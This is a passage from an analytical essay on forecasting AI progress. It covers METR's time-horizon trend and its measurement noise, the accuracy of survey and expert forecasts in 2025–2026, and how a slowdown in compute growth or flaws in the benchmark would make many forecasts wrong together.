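METR measures only a few leading models a year, and each measurement is imprecise. In a January 2026 note, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, or two years of progress at the old rate. The enlarged task suite narrowed it to 2.1 doublings.

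An example shows how long it takes to measure a new slope with data like these. Suppose the horizon now doubles every four months, a new leading model appears every three months, and each measurement is typically off by half a doubling, which is close to the precision of the enlarged suite. An analyst who knows the size of this noise fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. If the points happen to fall exactly on the true line, the analyst gets these intervals:

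| Data since the bend | Models | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 2.1 to 53 months |
| 1 year | 5 | 2.8 to 6.8 months |
| 2 years | 9 | 3.4 to 4.8 months |

Six months of data are compatible with both very fast growth and almost none. A year of data only just rules out the old seven-month doubling time. In practice the noise may be smaller, because METR gives the models mostly the same tasks, and an error that raises every model's horizon equally doesn't affect the slope. But analysts usually choose the date of a suspected bend after looking at the graph, which makes it easier to find a bend where there is none.

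The summer of 2025 shows how measurement error could hide the acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3. On the old suite, METR put o3's horizon at 94 minutes and GPT-5's at 138, which implies a doubling time of 6.7 months, almost exactly the old trend. The January revision changed these figures to 121 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 4.5 months. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, but everyone who compared these two in August 2025 saw the same misleadingly small increase.

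That month Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, but he still thought progress was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate. The results looked modest to him because, before the year began, he had seen reasonably strong arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then. In 2026 he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* why he had changed his mind. The doubling time for 2025 had turned out to be about 3.5 months, two models from late 2025 had performed well above his expectations, and the next generation had exceeded his expectations again.

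### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Comparing doubling times by eye doesn't show how much of the difference is noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a more formal test on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

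Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to only the early data, used it to predict the later data, then added one more observation and repeated. It scored the curves mainly by their typical error on results up to six months ahead. This is a fairer test than measuring how closely each curve fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past noise and still predict badly.

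On three of the four measures, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch AI selected the models in different ways, including a method that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

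WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Forecasters who applied the faster trend to all kinds of work would be going beyond this evidence.

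The test is good evidence that the trend accelerated, but much weaker evidence of how it will continue. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. A new straight line and a hyperbola can give similar predictions for the next six months and very different ones for the next five years.

Epoch AI published the test 19 months after OpenAI released the first reasoning models. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four at that release, anyone who kept using the seven-month trend until the test confirmed the change would by then have been too low by a factor of about four.

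### Forecasts halfway between two trends

Some forecasters knew about the possible bend in the trend and still underestimated the growth. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for the bend and forecast that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

The forecast looked too low within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take the implied doubling every two months literally, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 at least sometimes completed 14 of the suite's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

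The January forecast now looks better than it did in March, and the March revision may turn out to be further off. According to Faisal, METR's November update found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low, with the outcome at the edge of Cotra's stated range, and the March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over.

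Todd, a writer on AI who scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, gives a similar account of his own errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would continue or return to the old rate. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

Forecasting the halfway point between two trends can be reasonable. Suppose doubling times of four and seven months seem equally likely. Over a year they give 3.0 and 1.7 doublings, so the average forecast is 2.4. That will be about 0.6 doublings too low if the fast trend continues and about 0.6 too high if the slow one does. A hundred forecasters who reason this way will all miss in the same direction, even though none could have done better with the same information. Part of the shared error in 2025 was probably unavoidable in this way. Such errors became harder to excuse after METR's January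 revision, which led Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, to shorten their doubling times.

### The 2025 survey

The acceleration did not lead every forecaster to underestimate every result. Around the start of 2025, 421 people submitted forecasts for the end of that year to AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
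|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
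| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly perfect. FrontierMath was hard to forecast because the best score had to rise twentyfold from the figure in the first column, but some respondents were helped by OpenAI's announcement around that time that its o3 model had scored 24%. The SWE-bench forecast was too high. Some respondents had argued that developers were training hard for that benchmark, or that scores rise quickly once they reach the middle of their range. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why scores stopped near 81%.

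The forecasts had their largest error on Cybench, and excessive trust in a trend did not cause it. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their answers, some did not extrapolate at all and said only that the benchmark looked hard. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The survey supplied a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. If the median respondent worked from the supplied figure, they forecast 3.4-fold growth, while revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold from the correct base. The forecast was too low by 0.93 doublings, with 0.45 due to the outdated base and 0.48 to the growth rate. So about half the error may have come from shared evidence that the organisers could have corrected,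 and half from a growth rate that most respondents set too low.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Respondents had doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training in biology, an opinion that has little to do with any capability trend.

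Five of the seven numerical medians in the table were too low, two of them only slightly. If errors were equally likely in either direction and the questions were independent, at least five of seven would fall on the same side about 45% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a common bias. The respondents were also an unusual group. Most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, those who expected this to happen after 2030 scored about as well as the rest.

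Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress sometimes overestimated it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo did worst relative to other respondents on RE-Bench, where he predicted more progress than occurred. A colleague did worst on SWE-bench Verified, for the same reason.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

Forecasts for 2026 did much worse. Todd compared several groups' predictions, using questions from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel on AI, and other public forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

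Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. Models had already reached 40% at the end of 2025, and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average in each group. Models scored 53% a year before that date. Todd partly blames misjudging the shape of the trend. On a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to a later rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

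Revenue surprised people with very different opinions of AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario underestimated revenue even though it overestimated overall progress, which its authors judged to be moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Todd may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

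The panel's forecasts of METR's time-horizon series are the clearest case of groups agreeing on a number that was too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to Todd, models had already reached three hours in April, but METR did not publish the result for Claude Mythos Preview until 8 May, near the end of the survey.

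Extending 1.5 hours to the end of the year with different doubling times gives the following:

| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The experts' median is exactly what the old seven-month rate implies, although METR had published the faster rates almost three months earlier. Todd forecast six hours, close to what the 131-day rate implies, and thought in October that the forecast was on track. So at least part of the panel's error looks avoidable.

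The match doesn't prove that the experts used the seven-month rate. The same panel also estimated when models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even at the seven-month rate, models would reach that horizon in September 2027. Many participants must have expected progress to slow down, or answered without extending a trend. The groups' medians also differed by up to nine years on this question, although their forecasts for the end of 2026 were within half an hour of each other.

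Groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress in similar ways before METR's series existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups were equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics that resolved by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that language models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters were further off, giving the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

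AI researchers missed by even more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new ideas. No widely used trend line gave a date anywhere near 2054. On questions like this, more people would have done better by extrapolating the benchmark scores.

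### Timelines that moved together

People's predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work better than people, also moved together. During 2023 and 2024, most well-known forecasters who had published more than one date moved theirs earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later, as did Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Todd, a rare exception, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone in this group who published a revision moved their date earlier. In November, many moved theirs earlier again, including Davidson, after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

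The forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their own definitions between forecasts, but the directions of their revisions are clear. The simplest explanation for the joint revisions is that the forecasters all read the same news. Good forecasters should move together when new public evidence appears, just as weather forecasters all raise the chance of rain when a storm changes course. Joint revisions therefore show that forecasters share evidence, and possibly a way of interpreting it, but not that the new forecasts are wrong.

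The move to later dates in 2025 is still hard to explain, because METR's horizons were growing unusually fast that year. One reason is that forecasters revise when they are surprised, and some had expected even faster growth, as in Greenblatt's eight-hour scenario. Another possible reason is that until January 2026, METR's published horizon for GPT-5 was about a third lower than its later estimate, which made progress look slightly slower to everyone who relied on it. That error alone is too small to explain changes of a year or more in people's dates, but it affected all of them in the same direction.

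### Why one period can't measure the correlation

It is hard to estimate from these misses how correlated AI forecasters' errors are, mainly because the questions resolved within about two years and the same surprise affected them all. The models that raised scores on FrontierMath also raised them on Cybench, extended the time horizons METR measured and attracted paying customers, so ten such questions are closer to one independent observation than to ten.

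In the second section's model of shared and private error, the correlation depends on C, the variance of the shared part. A large panel can reveal the shared error on one occasion, but C measures how much that error varies between occasions. Suppose the private variance is 1, and shared errors are normally distributed around zero, with an observed mean square of 1. The best estimate of the correlation is then 0.5, but its uncertainty depends on how many independent occasions contributed.

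| Independent occasions | 95% interval for the correlation | Ceiling on the effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 to 0.999 | 1.0 to 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.21 to 0.98 | 1.0 to 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.68 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

With only one occasion to judge from, an unlimited crowd of AI forecasters could be as informative as anywhere from one to six independent forecasters. More participants or more questions about the same year would hardly narrow this range.

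Data from one period also can't show whether errors came from a lasting bias or a one-off shock. Suppose two forecasters both guess one doubling too low on each of many questions, plus unrelated individual errors that are typically half a doubling. If an analyst assumes errors average zero in the long run, as Diebold and colleagues did for economists, the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.8. If the analyst first subtracts each person's average error, the correlation is zero. The first method is right if the miss came from a surprise that could have gone either way, and the second if these people always underestimate AI.

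Published results usually give only a group's median, which shows how far off the group was as a whole but not how its members' errors compare. Another problem is that Todd chose which forecasts to score after seeing how fast AI had progressed. To measure the correlation properly, researchers would need the same people's individual forecasts over many years, including years when AI progressed more slowly than expected. AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, which will give it a second year of results.

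## What a slowdown in compute growth would do to the forecasts

Forecasters mostly erred in 2025 and 2026 because trends became steeper, which made their predicted dates too late. If growth in computing power slowed, several trends would probably flatten at once, and people who had extended any of them would expect milestones too early.

### Compute as a common cause

A developer that obtains more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue may then all rise because of the added compute. When forecasts based on two of these trends give the same date, part of the agreement comes from this shared cause.

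In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues based their earlier dates mainly on METR's time horizons, but also mentioned that Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year. Revenue added some information because it depends on what customers will pay for, but a shortage of chips would probably slow both trends. Revenue also pays for chips, so disappointing revenue could slow compute growth and, later, the growth of time horizons.

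Algorithmic progress may itself depend partly on compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to developers replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer and finding a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes save proportionally more computation in larger training runs. Measured algorithmic efficiency could therefore improve steadily because training runs kept growing, even if researchers discovered little that was new.

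### From compute growth to horizon growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turned this idea into a model, which offers a reason why OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate since 2018. The similar growth rates alone are weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will look closely related on a graph.

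Its first equation makes the time horizon Y depend only on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C).

Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and let g stand for a growth rate. The horizon then grows at

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)].

The second equation describes where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E, and new ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate of A is proportional to

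E^λ / A^β,

where λ measures how much experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If algorithms improve too quickly for the available experiments, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles at

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E).

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that it gets halfway there within months while compute is growing as fast as it is now. If a developer also keeps the same split between training and experiments, C and E both grow at the rate of its total research compute, and the equations combine into

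g(Y) = γ(1 + λ/β) × g(research compute).

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so the ratio of their growth rates must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the number of times compute doubles each year would also halve the number of times the horizon doubles. For example, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

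The estimates are 0.454 for γ and about 0.95 for λ/β, which make the multiplier 0.89, so each doubling of research compute adds 0.89 doublings to the horizon. About half of that comes directly from larger training runs and the rest from better algorithms.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

The model implies that if algorithms stay fixed, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that its developer trained in much the same way.

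The analysis fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The common slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient use of compute for some sizes. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

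This support is encouraging but limited. The test covers only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. Other models could also produce a straight line. The test concerns only the link between training compute and the horizon, so it provides no evidence that experimental compute is what limits algorithmic progress.

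The slight flattening suggests diminishing returns. A curve that let γ fall as compute increased explained 97% of the variation. More flexible curves nearly always fit better, but this one has much worse implications for the forecasts.

### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues projected horizons using OpenAI's forecasts of its computing budget up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, then more slowly.

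With the slowdown, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than simple extrapolation implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

A simplified example starts from the first section's horizons for November 2025, five hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, with a doubling time of seven months. If compute growth halves two years later, each remaining doubling takes an extra seven months. The 50% horizon is then 1.6 doublings short of a working month and reaches it 11 months late. The 80% horizon is four doublings short and reaches it 28 months late.

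Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further. With the curve that lets γ fall, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

These projections start from a trend that now looks too slow. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the 50% horizon will reach one month in July 2027, and the 80% horizon will reach it in about May 2028. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would hardly affect either date, but it could delay harder milestones, such as the one-year horizon at 80% reliability that Kokotajlo assumed for an Automated Coder.

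### Assumptions that could fail

The recent acceleration is already a problem for strict proportionality. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to about four, but Epoch AI's estimate of training compute growth stayed near fivefold a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, although they were very unsure.

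Kokotajlo offered a possible explanation in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post. Companies began scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024, and could do so quickly because it was a small part of training. Once it takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, and horizon growth should return towards its long-run rate. In that case, the rise in the multiplier would be temporary. There was no sign of such a return in November 2026, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

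Developers can also offset some of a slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues put training at about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If OpenAI raised that to a fifth, training compute would double while experimental compute fell by only 11%. Their estimates imply that effective compute would eventually rise by about 0.84 doublings without any new chips. But a developer can't keep doubling training's share, so this would only help for a while.

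The most important assumption is that labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In a version of their model that includes human researchers, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the growth of human staff is a poor guide to what happens if AI starts doing the research.

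The same equation gives the AI labour needed to offset a slowdown. Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. With the labour share of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, the effective research workforce would have to grow by an extra factor of about four every year. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa assumes a labour share of 0.12 to 0.35. Even at the top of that range, the workforce would have to grow by an extra factor of about 29 a year.

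Automation could supply some of this. In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so raising automation from 50% of tasks to 90% makes the workforce five times as effective. That would offset about a year of the slowdown if the labour share is the higher value, or about six months if it is 0.35. Going from 90% to 98% would multiply the workforce's effectiveness by five again. So AI labour could cancel the slowdown for several years only if automation advanced very quickly or labour mattered more than Kwa assumes.

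Researchers disagree about whether limited compute would prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance it won't. The AI Futures Project notes that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* takes the opposite view, because it puts much more weight on shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. Evidence from 2017 to 2023 also suggests that the most valuable innovations bring most of their benefit in large training runs, which would make a compute bottleneck more likely.

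METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence that AI labour speeds up AI progress, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be if compute for experiments were scarce, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time. For now, it seems too pessimistic to assume that progress would slow in strict proportion to compute growth, but the argument that AI labour would fully offset a large slowdown depends on levels of automation that nobody has yet observed.

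Kwa's model allows for both effects. It assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then by a yearly factor that falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. Its median date of 2032 for almost full automation already includes this slowdown. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people deliberately slow AI or progress stalls. His example of a stall combines slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 with a lack of breakthroughs and of new ways to spend resources, so a compute slowdown alone would not be enough to cause it.

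### What the evidence from 2026 implies about future compute

Growth in the leading developers' compute had not clearly slowed by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

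OpenAI's plans for 2027 imply slightly slower growth. The company expected its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold.

A larger slowdown becomes likely once the leading developers can no longer take a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, fourfold growth would require world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

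The total supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the leading developers' portion of it. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and now grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the leading developers' growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, horizon growth would slow by about a third under Whitfill and colleagues' model. A seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 10.6 months, and a four-month one to six.

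Larger projects take longer to build. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long investors must wait for projects of each size.

| Investment in compute | What a developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
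| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Investors prefer to see the returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow growth. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. This estimate puts the first trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, rather than 2030 on the earlier trend. Developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for it. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year, so the planned tripling in 2026 shows that the slowdown had not yet begun.

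Training runs should also reach a practical limit on their length around 2027. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that they have grown 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

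A shortage of data could reduce the benefit of extra compute even if compute keeps growing. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, calculates that a very large model trained in 2026 might need 400 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and compares this with about 240 trillion in the unfiltered Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Training on the same text repeatedly helps to some extent.

Money looks less likely to run out soon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion that investors lent for Anthropic's expansion. Lenders arranged much of it when Anthropic's annualised revenue was still around $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips involved, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt.

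Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine cloud companies' spending will rise by 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027. If chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, 60% more spending would buy about 2.4 times as much computing power as the year before. Some Wall Street analysts have trimmed their forecasts, but companies that rent out chips have customers lined up for years, according to Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*.

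High demand can slow research, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (summarised in its *AI scaling*). Total compute could then keep growing while the part available for experiments and training grew more slowly.

On balance, these figures suggest a gradual slowdown around 2028 or later. The timing is uncertain, and earlier warnings have been premature. In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected that AI researchers would have to rely less on using ever more compute. Greenblatt at Redwood Research expected AI progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but then changed his forecast to faster progress.

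### Which forecasts would fail together

Forecasts that extrapolate a trend over calendar time are the most vulnerable to a slowdown in compute growth. They include METR's simple extrapolation of time horizons, the linear extrapolation of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the projection of AI companies' revenue to $100 trillion a year. None of them includes compute as a variable, so each assumes that compute will keep growing as it did over the period the data covers, or that something else will make up for slower growth.

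Forecasts that model compute explicitly would be less wrong than those that don't. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if events continued at 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the move from full automation of coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, their estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

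These forecasts share a projected path for compute, so a mistake in that path would move several of them in the same direction. Kwa chose near-term growth to match Epoch AI's estimates and later growth to approximate the AI Futures Model. Compute could also grow faster than projected. Kwa's 2.6-fold annual growth is well below the fourfold growth of OpenAI's total compute, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

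| Kind of forecast | If compute slows soon and sharply | If compute keeps growing at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| A line extended over time | Much too early | About right, if nothing else changes |
| A model with a compute path | Too early, by less | Too late |
| An argument from bottlenecks outside compute | Less affected | Less affected |
| A survey | Depends on what respondents relied on | Depends on what respondents relied on |

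The earlier example shows how this affects an average. Three forecasters extend trends with doubling times of six, seven and eight months, and predict that the 80% horizon will reach a working month on dates from August 2029 to October 2030. Three others use the same doubling times but all take their compute path from one source, which projects that compute growth will halve in November 2028. Suppose the true doubling time is seven months.

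| Forecasts in the average | Average date | Error if compute growth halves in November 2027 | Error if it never slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines over time | March 2030 | 28 months early | None |
| Three models with a compute path | July 2031 | 12 months early | 16 months late |
| All six | November 2030 | 20 months early | 8 months late |

With the early slowdown, the horizon reaches a month in July 2032, almost two years after the latest of the three line-based dates. If the early slowdown and no slowdown are equally likely, the errors of the line-based forecasts have a correlation of about 0.84, even after subtracting their average error. At that correlation, any number of line-based forecasters would count as at most 1.2 independent ones.

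Including the compute models reduces the worst error but adds some error if compute never slows. The three models' dates are still wrong together in both cases, because they all use the same compute path.

Forecasters who expected AI progress in 2025 and 2026 to come later than it did might reasonably move all their remaining dates earlier. If compute growth then slowed, that adjustment would increase the error in their remaining forecasts.

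## Errors in the measure that everyone uses

Forecasts can fail even when a trend continues as expected, if the measure doesn't track the ability that people want to predict. METR calculates time horizons from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but many people who extend its trend want to know when AI will do a programmer's or researcher's job. If AI's horizon on real work were always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, everyone who took dates for real work directly from METR's trend would be too early by the same amount.

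### Errors in level and in slope

A measure has an error in level if it is wrong by a constant factor, and an error in slope if it grows at a different rate from the real ability. Suppose the measured horizon is K times the real one and doubles every d months, while the real one doubles every r months. A milestone that is n doublings above the measured horizon is n + log₂K doublings above the real one, so a forecast that uses the measured horizon is too early by

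r × log₂K + (r − d) × n months.

The first part is the same for every milestone, and the second grows with n. The table starts from a measured horizon of five hours that doubles every four months. The level error is a factor of ten, and the slope error is the difference between the measured doubling time of four months and a real one of six.

| Milestone | Doublings away | Level error only | Slope error only | Both |
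|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.1 | 13 months early | 10 months early | 30 months early |
| One working year | 8.6 | 13 months early | 17 months early | 37 months early |
| Three working years | 10.2 | 13 months early | 20 months early | 40 months early |

Forecasters can allow for a level error by choosing a higher milestone. Kokotajlo did something like this in April 2026 when he required an 80% horizon of a year for an Automated Coder, although few programming tasks take that long. Anyone who corrected his forecast for the full gap between METR's tasks and real work would count part of that gap twice.

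### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from how often the models completed it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

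In tests that each left out a fifth of the task families, the curve predicted results on the omitted families better than a straight line did on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

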